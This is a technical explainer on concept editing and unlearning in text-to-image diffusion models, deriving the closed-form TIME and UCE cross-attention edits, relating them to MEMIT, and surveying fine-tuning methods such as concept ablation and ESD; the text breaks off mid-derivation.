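# Concept editing as unlearning: redirecting an unwanted concept to a safe target in text-to-image models

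## What do concept editing and unlearning mean?

Concept editing changes a trained text-to-image model so that it stops producing one particular kind of content. For example, given the prompt "painting of olive trees in the style of Van Gogh", an unedited model produces olive trees in swirling, heavy strokes. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) aims to make the same prompt produce an ordinary painting of olive trees. The user can still type the artist's name and get a picture, but the name is meant to have no effect beyond that of the word "painting". *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) does something similar with the name of the artist Kelly Mckernan, which it redirects to the word "art".

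In this example, Van Gogh's style is the unwanted concept and generic painting is the safe target. An unwanted concept can also be an object, a character (Kumari and colleagues use Grumpy Cat, with "cat" as the safe target) or a whole category of content such as nudity. Redirection is any change to the model that makes it treat a prompt for the unwanted concept as a prompt for the safe target. Researchers often call the outcome "unlearning" or "erasure". Both words imply more than a changed picture, and understanding how much more requires a rough idea of how the model turns a prompt into an image.

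### From prompt to picture

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. During training, engineers add random noise to an image and train a network to predict that noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise, removes some of it, and repeats. Kumari and colleagues ran 50 such steps per image in their evaluation. SDXL-Turbo, the main model in the experiments of *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), needs one to four steps.

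Stable Diffusion, the model family at the centre of Kim and Qi's *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), follows a design by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. It has three parts. An autoencoder compresses images into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and can expand a latent back into pixels. A denoising network does the step-by-step work on the latent, which is far cheaper than working on pixels. And a text encoder supplies the prompt in a form that the denoising network can use. In training, the network minimises

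$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the true noise, $z_t$ the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ the encoded prompt and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's prediction.

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers. In Stable Diffusion, the encoder typically comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. It processes tokens in context, so in "a red bus" the embedding of "bus" also contains information about "red". In the same way, a name can affect the embeddings of other tokens in the prompt.

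The embeddings enter the denoising network through its cross-attention layers. Each of these layers holds two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, and multiplies every embedding $c$ by both. The first product, $k = W_k c$, is the key, and the second, $v = W_v c$, is the value. Meanwhile each location in the half-finished image produces a list of numbers of its own, the query $q$. The layer compares a location's query with all the keys and converts the matches into weights that add up to one:

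$$\text{weights} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

with $K$ the stack of keys and $d$ their length. The location then receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose a prompt mentions a bear and a bird, and some patch of the image gives "bear" a weight of 0.9 and "bird" 0.1. That patch receives $0.9\,v_{\text{bear}} + 0.1\,v_{\text{bird}}$ and will most likely turn into fur. So the key decides where in the image a word has its effect and the value decides what the word contributes there. The maps of these weights in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022), one map for each word of the prompt, make the "where" visible.

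In this design, the text enters the denoising network only through $W_k$ and $W_v$. An edit that changes their outputs for "Van Gogh" therefore changes what the network receives when a prompt includes the name. It does not change the later layers, which turn such signals into brushwork.

Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), makes the image follow the prompt more closely. At every step, the network predicts the noise once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler amplifies the difference by computing $\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + \alpha\,(\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing))$ with $\alpha > 1$. One network can make both predictions because its developers replace the prompt with an empty one in a random share of training examples.

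### Unlearning and the retraining standard

The word "unlearning" comes from an older legal problem. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to demand that companies delete their personal data. Deleting a row from a database is easy, but removing its influence from a trained model is hard, because that influence is mixed into the weights with the influence of everybody else's data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, trace the idea of using unlearning to comply with the regulation to about 2016. They add that machine learning researchers commonly read Article 17 as covering trained models, but that lawyers have not settled whether it does.

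If it does, the company has two obvious but unattractive options. It can discard the whole model over one person's objection, or it can train a new one without that person's data and repeat this for each new request. Rombach and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the most powerful diffusion models of the time often took hundreds of GPU days to train. Machine unlearning began as the search for a way to get the model that retraining would have produced with less computation.

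Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on language models, set out the formal version. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the forget set, the part of $D$ whose influence has to go. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so retraining on $D \setminus F$ (everything except $F$) can end in many slightly different models, some likelier than others. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same models with the same probabilities. Exactness is rarely within reach for large models, and most work settles for approximate unlearning, in which the two distributions may differ by at most some tolerance $\tau$. A popular way to measure closeness comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. With $X$ the unlearned model and $Y$ the retrained one, it requires that for every set $S$ of possible outcomes

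$$\Pr[X \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[Y \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged. Yoon and colleagues allow other distances, and they allow comparisons of behaviour as well as of weights. The baseline is what they hold fixed: always the model retrained without $F$. This is the retraining standard.

Under this standard, an unlearned model may still be able to draw what the removed records show. If a photographer withdraws one picture of the Eiffel Tower, a model retrained without it would still draw the tower well from thousands of other pictures, and so should the unlearned model. If the unlearned model drew a radio mast instead, it would fail, because no retrained model would do that. The standard also requires someone to be able to say which records are in $F$.

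### A concept has no list of records

Research on unlearning in image models has split into data unlearning and concept unlearning. *Data unlearning* removes particular training examples, and *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) links it to the right to be forgotten. *Concept unlearning* stops a model from producing a type of content, such as nude or violent images or copyrighted material. According to the same paper, there are many practical solutions for concept unlearning but relatively little work on data unlearning.

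The two goals still often share a definition. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) applies machine unlearning to "specific data points or concepts", then uses the retraining standard as its formula, with a set of data to be forgotten. For a single photograph, that set is one file. For Van Gogh's style, it might include his paintings, but also photographs of museum walls, posters, coffee mugs, student copies, and pictures by people who admired him. Nobody has a list of all these images, and reasonable people would disagree about which ones to include.

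Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman to illustrate the difficulty. Removing every copyrighted image of the character that anyone can find would still leave pictures of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. Removing everything that could help a model reconstruct him, such as comic books, spiders, red and blue, and the human figure, would cost the model a great deal that nobody objected to. They also cite CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it does contain people's own snapshots, some from places like Disney World. The prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces a recognisable mouse, even though CommonCanvas is about as close as anyone gets to a model that meets the retraining standard for the unlicensed images.

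A model may also never again output a given picture while its weights still carry the picture's influence. Bogen and colleagues separate *removal*, which targets the effect of training data on the weights, from *suppression*, which targets the model's outputs, and they count model editing as suppression. An artist who objects to the use of her paintings in training wants removal, but if she objects to strangers using her name to request imitations of her work, suppression might satisfy her, provided it holds. Researchers disagree about whether suppression by redirection should be called unlearning, and Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word for the retraining standard.

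### How editing came into it

Model editing developed separately from unlearning, and its purpose was not to make models forget. An editor changes a small, chosen part of a model's weights to alter one thing the model does, and tries to leave its other behavior unchanged. Gandikota and colleagues trace the approach from generative vision models, where users could rewrite individual rules, to language models, where editors replaced stored facts, and then to text-to-image models.

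TIME, introduced in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), was one of the first text-to-image editors. It was designed to change a model's defaults. For example, a prompt for "a pack of roses" usually gives red ones, though it mentions no colour. The user supplies a source prompt ("a pack of roses") and a destination prompt ("a pack of blue roses"), and TIME alters $W_k$ and $W_v$ so that the source behaves like the destination. These matrices are convenient to edit because keys and values depend only on the text, not on the denoising step or the image so far, so one edit applies at every step of every image. The edit is closed-form, meaning a formula gives the new weights directly, without step-by-step training.

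Kumari and colleagues hold that creators should be able to opt out of a model at any time, for any image they have made, which rules out retraining the model for each request. The unlearning methods they knew of typically needed quantities such as the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, and computing these for billions of weights and billions of images wasn't feasible. Stable Diffusion comes with a filter that returns a black image when it detects unsafe content, but Gandikota and colleagues point out that anyone who has the code and the weights can easily switch it off. Concept editing changes the weights themselves, which researchers hoped would be harder to undo.

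The step that joined the two literatures is, I think one can fairly say of neither side, a technical one.

Kumari and colleagues asked what a model should produce in place of an unwanted concept. Their answer was a broader or similar concept that the user chooses. A request to forget then has the same form as a request to edit, because both name a source and a destination. To forget Van Gogh's style, for example, the source is "Van Gogh painting" and the destination is "painting".

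Gandikota and colleagues built on this similarity. They generalised TIME's formula so that one procedure could redirect an artist's name to "art", redirect "nudity" to the empty prompt, or balance the race and gender of the people the model generates for "doctor". They also added a list of preserved concepts, whose outputs the edit should not change. Their edit takes less than a minute, while the fine-tuning method of Kumari and colleagues takes about five minutes per concept. Neither method needs the original training data.

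### Measures and vocabulary

Four measures recur in the experiments on these edits.

- Classifier accuracy is the share of generated images in which an image classifier still recognises the unwanted concept.
- CLIP score is the similarity between an image and a text according to CLIP, so a successful edit should lower it for the unwanted concept's name and keep it high for ordinary prompts.
- FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares two large collections of images through the statistics of features that a recognition network extracts from them, and a low value means that the collections look alike.
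- LPIPS measures how different two individual images look, for example the pictures that the original and the edited model make from the same prompt and the same starting noise.

Metrics differ in name and in whether a higher or lower score is better. Kim and Qi define an "Erasure Success Rate" for which lower is better, since it counts the images where the concept survived. *Concept Acupuncturist*, from October 2026, still uses a classifier-based forgetting rate, a CLIP-based accuracy and FID, so the metrics have changed little since 2023. All of them evaluate images the model generates from a set of prompts, and none involves a comparison with a retrained model.

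Researchers use the phrase "target concept" in two opposite senses. Kumari and colleagues use it for the unwanted concept, Van Gogh, and call the safe target the "anchor". Kim and Qi use both senses. When they explain the methods, "target" means the destination, so Van Gogh is the concept to erase and "Artist" is the target. When they describe the metrics, the target concept is the one that a method removes. A report that an edited model's images "match the target" can thus mean that the edit worked or that it failed.

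## How does the edit work?

In a closed-form edit, the editor looks for a new cross-attention matrix that gives the safe target's output when it receives the unwanted concept, but stays close to the original matrix. These goals conflict, so the editor penalizes deviation from each and chooses the matrix with the smallest total penalty. Because cross-attention multiplies embeddings by this matrix and the penalties are squared distances, a formula gives the best matrix in one step.

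### TIME's formula

Take one of the matrices that the edit may change, $W_k$ or $W_v$, and call its present value $W_{old}$. Let $c$ be the embedding of the unwanted concept and $c^*$ the embedding of the safe target. TIME, the method from *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, chooses the $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \|Wc_i - W_{old}\,c_i^*\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W - W_{old}\|_F^2 .$$

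The first term is the squared distance between the new matrix's output for the unwanted concept and the old matrix's output for the safe target. The second is the sum of the squared changes to the matrix's entries (the subscript $F$ stands for Frobenius, the name of this norm). The positive number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. A large $\lambda$ keeps the matrix near its old value, while a small one lets it change as much as the redirection requires.

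The sum runs over tokens. To turn roses blue, TIME pairs each source token with the same word in the destination prompt, such as "roses" with "roses", and discards the embedding of "blue". This works because the text encoder has already mixed information about "blue" into the embedding of "roses" in the destination prompt.

To find the minimum, differentiate with respect to $W$ and set the result to zero:

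$$\sum_i 2\,(Wc_i - W_{old}c_i^*)\,c_i^T + 2\lambda\,(W - W_{old}) = 0 .$$

Here $c_i^T$ is the embedding written as a row, so that $c_ic_i^T$ is a square matrix containing the product of every pair of entries. Collecting the terms with $W$ on the left gives

$$W\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_ic_i^T\Big) = \lambda W_{old} + \sum_i W_{old}\,c_i^*c_i^T ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the bracket gives the answer:

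$$W = \Big(\lambda W_{old} + \sum_i W_{old}\,c_i^*c_i^T\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_ic_i^T\Big)^{-1}.$$

The inverse exists whenever $\lambda > 0$. A square matrix lacks an inverse only if it sends some non-zero vector $x$ to zero, and for this bracket $x^T(\cdot)\,x = \lambda\|x\|^2 + \sum_i (c_i\cdot x)^2$, which is positive for every non-zero $x$. The objective is also bowl-shaped, so the formula gives its only minimum.

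TIME edits Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 16 cross-attention layers, and applies the formula to the key and value matrices of each. These 32 matrices hold 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters. The layers all receive the same embeddings from the text encoder, so editing one layer doesn't change the text input to the others, and TIME can solve all 32 problems in parallel. The whole edit takes about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

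The formula computes the new matrix from only the old matrix and text embeddings. It uses no images, so the edit can only redirect a concept to something the model can already draw. Across TIME's test edits, success correlated at 0.73 with how well the unedited model handled the destination prompt.

### A single edit is a rank-one change

With only one embedding to redirect, the formula simplifies a good deal. Write $W = W_{old} + \Delta$ and substitute this into the equation before the inverse. The terms without $\Delta$ mostly cancel, leaving

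$$\Delta\,(\lambda I + cc^T) = W_{old}\,(c^* - c)\,c^T .$$

The row $c^T$ passes through the bracket almost unchanged, since $c^T(\lambda I + cc^T) = (\lambda + \|c\|^2)\,c^T$. Inverting the bracket therefore amounts to dividing by $\lambda + \|c\|^2$, and for any input $x$ the edited matrix gives

$$Wx = W_{old}\,x + W_{old}\,(c^* - c)\,\frac{c\cdot x}{\lambda + \|c\|^2}.$$

$\Delta$ is a rank-one matrix because it is the product of one column, $W_{old}(c^*-c)$, and one row, $c^T$. It can change every entry of $W$, but its effect on an input $x$ depends only on the dot product $c\cdot x$, which measures how much $x$ overlaps with the unwanted concept. If there is no overlap, the output stays the same. Otherwise, the output shifts along the line from the old concept's output to the safe target's, in proportion to the overlap.

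$W_{old}$ also stands at the left of both terms, so it factors out:

$$W = W_{old}M, \qquad M = I + \frac{(c^*-c)\,c^T}{\lambda + \|c\|^2}.$$

$M$ depends on the two embeddings and on $\lambda$, but not on which of the 32 matrices is being edited. So if an editor uses the same embeddings and the same $\lambda$ throughout, the edit changes millions of weights but has exactly the same effect as inserting the single matrix $M$ between the original network's text encoder and its cross-attention layers.

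### A worked example

Suppose that embeddings had three entries and that $W_{old}$ were the identity, so that the old layer returned whatever it received. Let the unwanted concept, say Van Gogh's style, be $c = (1,0,0)$. Let the safe target, "painting", be $c^* = (0,1,0)$, and take $\lambda = 0.1$. Then $\lambda + \|c\|^2 = 1.1$, and the edited matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0 & 0\\ 0.91 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

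The edited matrix maps the name itself to $(0.09, 0.91, 0)$, which is ten parts safe target to one part Van Gogh. Some Van Gogh remains because the second penalty slightly limits how much the matrix changes.

A phrase that means much the same as the name, such as "the painter of The Starry Night", might have the embedding $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, where the first entry is what it shares with the name and the third is what it doesn't. Its overlap with $c$ is 0.6, so the edit moves it 0.6 times as far as it moves $c$, to $(0.05, 0.55, 0.8)$. Most of the shared part has moved to "painting", but the third entry is unchanged. If the rest of the network can produce Van Gogh's brushwork from that entry, the edit does nothing to prevent it.

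A neighbouring concept that nobody asked to remove, perhaps a contemporary of his, might have the embedding $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$. The edit moves it to $(0.05, 0.55, -0.8)$. The synonym moves by the same amount, $(-0.55, +0.55, 0)$, because the shift depends only on an embedding's dot product with $c$, which is 0.6 for both. Ideally, the synonym would move all the way and the neighbour would stay put. The vector $(0,0,1)$, which has no overlap with $c$, does not move, and neither does the safe target.

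TIME's experiments show the same pattern, although they concern changed assumptions rather than forbidden content. For the edit from "a dog" to "a green dog", the test prompts included related prompts that should also produce green animals ("a puppy", "a bulldog") and nearby prompts that shouldn't ("a cat", "a wolf"). Over 104 edits, 88% of the images for the edited prompt matched the destination, compared with 69% for the related prompts. For the nearby prompts, 68% of the images still matched their own prompt, down from 90% before the edit.

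The example leaves a tenth of Van Gogh because it gives $c$ a length of one. The edit moves the concept a fraction $\|c\|^2/(\lambda+\|c\|^2)$ of the way to the safe target, so the result depends on the size of $\lambda$ relative to the squared length of the embedding. For a vector of length one, $\lambda = 100$ would cut the fraction to 1%. In TIME's tuning experiments on eight edits, relatives matched the destination 60% of the time at $\lambda = 0.1$, 57% at 100, 37% at 10,000 and 22% at 100,000. This suggests that real embeddings have squared lengths well into the hundreds or higher, and that at the usual setting of 0.1 practically nothing of the old output remains for the exact tokens in the edit.

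TIME also uses $\lambda$ to control how far a concept is redirected. To make the model draw women and men equally often for a profession, it redirects, for example, "a CEO" to "a female CEO" and searches for the $\lambda$ at which about half the pictures show women. This is a partial redirection, whereas an editor removing an unwanted concept would normally want to redirect it fully.

### Adding preserved concepts

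TIME protects every direction of the embedding space equally, even those where nothing of interest lies. Gandikota and colleagues give the example of an edit to "doctor" that also changes "teacher". These side effects grow with the number of edits. When TIME made 82 changes at once, with $\lambda$ raised to 1,000, only 47% of neighbouring images still matched their prompts.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) lets the editor name what should stay. With $E$ the list of concepts to edit and $P$ the list of preserved concepts, it minimises

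$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\|Wc_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j\in P}\|Wc_j - W_{old}c_j\|^2 ,$$

where $v_i^*$ is the output that the editor wants for $c_i$. To remove a concept, the editor sets it to $W_{old}c^*$, the old output for the safe target. The same steps as before, differentiating and collecting terms, lead to

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^*c_i^T + \sum_{P} W_{old}\,c_jc_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_ic_i^T + \sum_{P} c_jc_j^T\Big)^{-1}.$$

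This time the inverse may not exist. Each product $cc^T$ has rank one, so it covers a single direction, and a sum of them covers at most as many directions as it has terms. If embeddings have $d$ entries and the two lists together contain fewer than $d$ concepts, then at least one direction $u$ is at right angles to all of them. The objective doesn't depend on $Wu$, so infinitely many matrices are equally optimal, and the formula fails because the bracket has no inverse. In the three-dimensional example with an empty $P$, the bracket would be $cc^T$, which has a 1 in one corner and zeros elsewhere. This would determine only the first column of $W$, and the other two could contain anything.

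Gandikota and colleagues add $d$ artificial preserved concepts, one along each coordinate axis. Their products sum to the identity matrix, so the bracket has full rank (it covers all $d$ directions) however short the list of real preserved concepts is. UCE reduces exactly to TIME's formula when these artificial terms have a weight of $\lambda$ and the real list is empty. UCE's object edits, such as the removal of "French horn", fall under this special case because they used no list of preserved concepts.

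When $\lambda$ is very small, the matrix in brackets still has an inverse, but computing it amplifies rounding errors because the matrix stretches some directions far more than others. TIME's solution became numerically unstable below $\lambda = 0.01$.

Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, write UCE with both safeguards visible, a weight $\lambda_1$ on the preserved concepts and a weight $\lambda_2$ on staying near the old matrix:

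$$W = W_{old}\Big(\sum_E c_i^*c_i^T + \lambda_1\sum_P c_jc_j^T + \lambda_2 I\Big)\Big(\sum_E c_ic_i^T + \lambda_1\sum_P c_jc_j^T + \lambda_2 I\Big)^{-1}.$$

As with TIME, $W_{old}$ factors out on the left, and the remaining factor depends only on text. The edit therefore still only relabels embeddings, though a list of preserved concepts makes the relabelling more selective.

### What preservation costs

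The three-dimensional example can show what the list does. Call the bracket that needs inverting $S$. For one edited concept, the derivation of the rank-one formula goes through as before, since the preserved terms cancel, and the result is

$$Wx = W_{old}\,x + W_{old}\,(c^*-c)\,\big(c^TS^{-1}x\big).$$

The number in the last bracket is the share of the move from $c$ to $c^*$ that an input makes. Under TIME, this share was the plain overlap divided by $\lambda + \|c\|^2$, but here the list of preserved concepts changes how the overlap is calculated. The next table gives the share for the example's four inputs, with $\lambda_2 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_1 = 1$.

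| Input | Nothing preserved | Neighbour preserved | Neighbour and $(0,0,1)$ preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted concept $(1,0,0)$ | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Synonym $(0.6,0,0.8)$ | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Neighbour $(0.6,0,-0.8)$ | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Unrelated $(0,0,1)$ | 0 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Preserving the neighbour cuts its share of the move from 0.55 to 0.07 and barely weakens the edit to the unwanted concept. But the unrelated vector, which TIME left unchanged, now makes more than half of the move. Adding that vector to the list of preserved concepts lowers its share to 0.21, though it also weakens the edit and leaves the neighbour less well protected.

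No linear map can avoid this, because the unwanted concept is itself a combination of the two preserved vectors. Adding 0.8 of $(0,0,1)$ to the neighbour gives $(0.6, 0, 0)$, which is a shorter version of $c$. A matrix that left both preserved vectors unchanged would therefore leave $c$ unchanged too. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, which leaves far more room to separate concepts, so conflicts should be milder. Long lists use up that room, though, and concepts on neither list may change in unintended ways.

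### Names with several tokens

TIME's rule of pairing each token with its match can't be applied to "Kelly Mckernan" and "art", because the name takes up more than one token and none of them matches "art". UCE instead pairs the last token of the unwanted name with the last token of the safe target and edits only that pair. CLIP's text encoder works from left to right, and each token's embedding includes information from the tokens before it, so the last token of a name is the first whose embedding can represent the whole name.

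"Kelly" therefore has no term of its own in the edit. It shifts only as far as its embedding overlaps with that of the final token, which is probably desirable because many other people are called Kelly. In "a Kelly Mckernan portrait of a woman", the embeddings of "portrait" and "woman" also carry some information about the name because these words come after it. They too shift only by overlap, so the style may still enter the picture through words that the editor never listed.

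TIME handles context differently. It repeats the edit with "a photo of", "an image of" and "a picture of" placed before both prompts, and includes all the resulting token pairs in one sum. In the tuning experiments at $\lambda = 0.1$, this raised the match for relatives from 60% to 68% but lowered the match for neighbours from 68% to 65%.

### The same formula in language models

The second method UCE builds on is MEMIT, which edits facts in language models. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT to change thousands of facts at once. For example, it can make a model complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball". MEMIT edits the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and treats a matrix in such a layer as an associative memory. The matrix's input vector encodes the subject, Michael Jordan, and its output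 vector encodes the information the model stores about him. Meng and colleagues call the input a "key" and the output a "memory". This "key" is unrelated to the keys in cross-attention.

They assume that training has already made the old matrix $W_0$ the least-squares fit to all the associations it stores. They then ask for the least-squares fit to the old associations and the new ones together. Let $K_1$ hold the new inputs, side by side as columns, and $M_1$ the outputs that the editor wants for them. The old associations satisfy their own equation, which drops out on subtraction, and the change to the matrix is

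$$\Delta = RK_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W_0K_1 .$$

$R$ is the error that the old matrix makes on the new associations, and $C_0$ is the sum of $kk^T$ over all the old inputs $k$. Because nobody has a list of everything a language model has memorised, Meng and colleagues estimate $C_0$ by running ordinary text through the model, averaging $kk^T$ over the inputs that reach the layer, and multiplying by a constant $\lambda$, typically 15,000. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as setting how strongly the edit retains stored associations relative to the new ones.

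UCE takes the same form if we solve for the change in the matrix instead of the matrix itself. The edited concepts serve as the new inputs, and $C_0$ becomes the sum of $c_jc_j^T$ over the preserved concepts. Gandikota and colleagues derive MEMIT from UCE by supposing that the preserved concepts cover most of the model's vocabulary. The three methods differ in what they use for $C_0$. TIME uses $\lambda I$, which penalizes changes in every direction equally. MEMIT uses a statistical average, which penalizes changes most in the directions that ordinary text uses most. UCE uses the concepts that the editor chooses to preserve.

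In practice, MEMIT takes more work than UCE. It finds each desired output by gradient descent, adjusting a vector until the model predicts "baseball", whereas UCE computes it from the safe target with a single multiplication. MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters). Because each layer feeds the next, MEMIT must edit them in order and recompute the inputs after each edit. TIME and UCE don't need to do this because each cross-attention layer receives the encoded prompt directly from the text encoder.

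An earlier method, ROME, changes one fact at a time. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME and MEMIT optimize the same objective, but ROME imposes the new association as an equality, while MEMIT adds it as another squared-error term. TIME approaches the equality version as $\lambda$ shrinks. In the limit, $Wc$ equals $W_{old}c^*$ exactly, and $W$ is the closest matrix to $W_{old}$ that satisfies this equality.

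The edit does not require a diffusion model. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) points out that UCE applies to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, and uses it as a baseline for that reason. The edit may not work equally well on every model, though. Novello and Tonello report that closed-form edits are weaker on Stable Diffusion XL, which has 340 million key and value parameters, than on version 1.5, which has 19 million. They suspect that information about a concept is spread too thinly over the larger matrices, and that an edit that minimizes total change makes only tiny adjustments throughout them.

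The algebra casts some doubt on this explanation. The edit multiplies $W_{old}$ by the same kind of relabelling matrix whatever the size of $W_{old}$, and the fraction of the distance that $c$ moves toward the target depends on $\lambda$ and the length of $c$, not on the number of parameters. If the name keeps its effect in the larger model, it may well influence the image through tokens or parts of the network that the edit doesn't change.

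### Is the old output gone?

In the worked example, the edited matrix has a determinant of 1/11. A matrix with a non-zero determinant is invertible, so the edited layer can still produce every output that the old layer could. For example, the input $(11,-10,0)$ produces Van Gogh's old output, $(1,0,0)$. The edit turns ten of the eleven units of Van Gogh into "painting", and the $-10$ cancels them, leaving one unit of Van Gogh.

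As $\lambda$ shrinks, the necessary input gets larger. At $\lambda = 0.001$ it is $(1001, -1000, 0)$. At $\lambda = 0$ no such input exists, because the matrix sends both $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ to $(0,1,0)$. The first entry of every output is then zero, so the layer has lost one direction.

That loss depends on a convenient feature of the example, namely that the safe target has no overlap with the unwanted concept. In general, the determinant of the relabelling matrix is

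$$\det M = \frac{\lambda + c\cdot c^*}{\lambda + \|c\|^2},$$

which is zero only if $c\cdot c^* = -\lambda$. If the two embeddings overlap positively, as one would expect of "Van Gogh painting" and "painting", the matrix stays invertible even at $\lambda = 0$. The input that restores the old output also becomes much less exotic. With a safe target of about $(0.5, 0.87, 0)$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, it is roughly $(1.83, -1.44, 0)$, about a sixth of the length of $(11,-10,0)$.

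This part of the example also applies to a full-sized model. Real key and value matrices aren't square and have no determinant, but $W = W_{old}M$ still holds, and an invertible $M$ leaves the set of possible outputs unchanged. With the same $M$ in every layer, one altered set of embeddings would restore the old keys and values in all the layers at once. The edit doesn't change the rest of the network, which would therefore turn them into the same image as before.

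The example doesn't show whether a typed prompt could produce such an input. The text encoder produces only certain vectors, and there may be no prompt whose embedding is near the required one. Someone with access to the weights can supply the vector directly or undo the multiplication.

The distances in the example also don't translate directly into pictures. If a synonym moves 55% of the way to "painting", the image won't keep 45% of Van Gogh's style. The change to the synonym's key passes through a softmax, which can amplify a small change or cancel it. Keys and values also don't matter equally. When TIME edited only the value matrices, the match for relatives dropped from 68% to 60%, while neighbours did somewhat better. Sixteen layers repeat this process at every denoising step, each working on an image that the others have already influenced. The weights between these layers were also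 trained on Van Gogh's pictures, and the edit leaves them unchanged.

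## Where else can a concept be redirected?

TIME and UCE act where the prompt enters the denoising network, but a concept can also be redirected elsewhere. Training can change what the whole denoising network predicts for an unwanted prompt, and editing the text encoder can replace the name's meaning before it reaches the network. Some newer image models have no separate cross-attention layers, so the edit has to be made in a different part of the model. Researchers have also tried this approach on language models, with a refusal as the safe target.

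### Training the denoising network

Kumari and colleagues match the network's final noise prediction, not the outputs of individual matrices. To remove Grumpy Cat, they have ChatGPT write 200 prompts that mention a cat, generate 1,000 images from these prompts with the original model, and then replace "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt. A training example consists of a picture of an ordinary cat, the prompt $c^*$ that produced it, and the altered prompt $c$. Training adds noise to the picture, which gives $z_t$, and minimises

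$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w_t\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c^*)) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\,\|\,\big].$$

Here $w_t$ is a weight that depends on the denoising step. The symbol sg stands for "stop gradient", which means training treats the prediction for "cat" as a constant and moves the prediction for "Grumpy Cat" toward it.

Kumari and colleagues derive this loss from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the distributions are the images the original model makes for the safe target and those the edited model makes for the unwanted prompt. A diffusion model makes an image in many small random steps, so the divergence splits into one term per step, and each term reduces to the distance between two noise predictions. Strictly, the prediction for "cat" should come from a frozen copy of the original network. To save memory,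 they use the network being trained for both predictions, assuming that its behaviour on cats hardly changes. They add the ordinary training loss on the cat pictures and their prompts to preserve that behaviour, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat" and training on one could easily disturb the other.

A simpler version trained the model on the prompt "photo of Grumpy Cat" paired with a picture of a random cat, as if the pair were ordinary data. This took longer to converge and did worse on Nemo and R2D2. A third approach had no safe target and maximised the training loss on pictures of the unwanted concept. Maximising the loss has no natural stopping point, unlike training the model to treat Grumpy Cat as an ordinary cat. With longer training, the model began to produce noise and did more damage to neighbouring concepts, such as the robot BB8 when the unwanted concept was R2D2.

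The same loss can train different parts of the model. Training only the token embeddings at the start of the text encoder removed a character about as well as training the key and value matrices when the prompt used the exact name, but a small spelling mistake could bring the character back. Training the key and value matrices was more robust to such mistakes but gave slightly worse results on neighbouring concepts. For memorised images, which the model reproduces almost exactly from a particular caption, training the whole denoising network worked best. Over eight such captions, the average share of near-copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%. The safe target was a set of paraphrases of the caption. Many of these paraphrases also reproduced the memorised image, so Kumari and colleagues moved the worst three to the list of unwanted prompts and removed the remaining copies from the training images.

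### Pushing away without a replacement

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, needs only the name of the unwanted concept. Its goal is to make an image $x$ less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta_0}(x)}{P_{\theta_0}(c\mid x)^{\eta}},$$

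where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the new ones, and $\eta$ for the strength of the push. By Bayes' rule, $P(c\mid x)$ is proportional to $P(x\mid c)/P(x)$. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to $x$ gives

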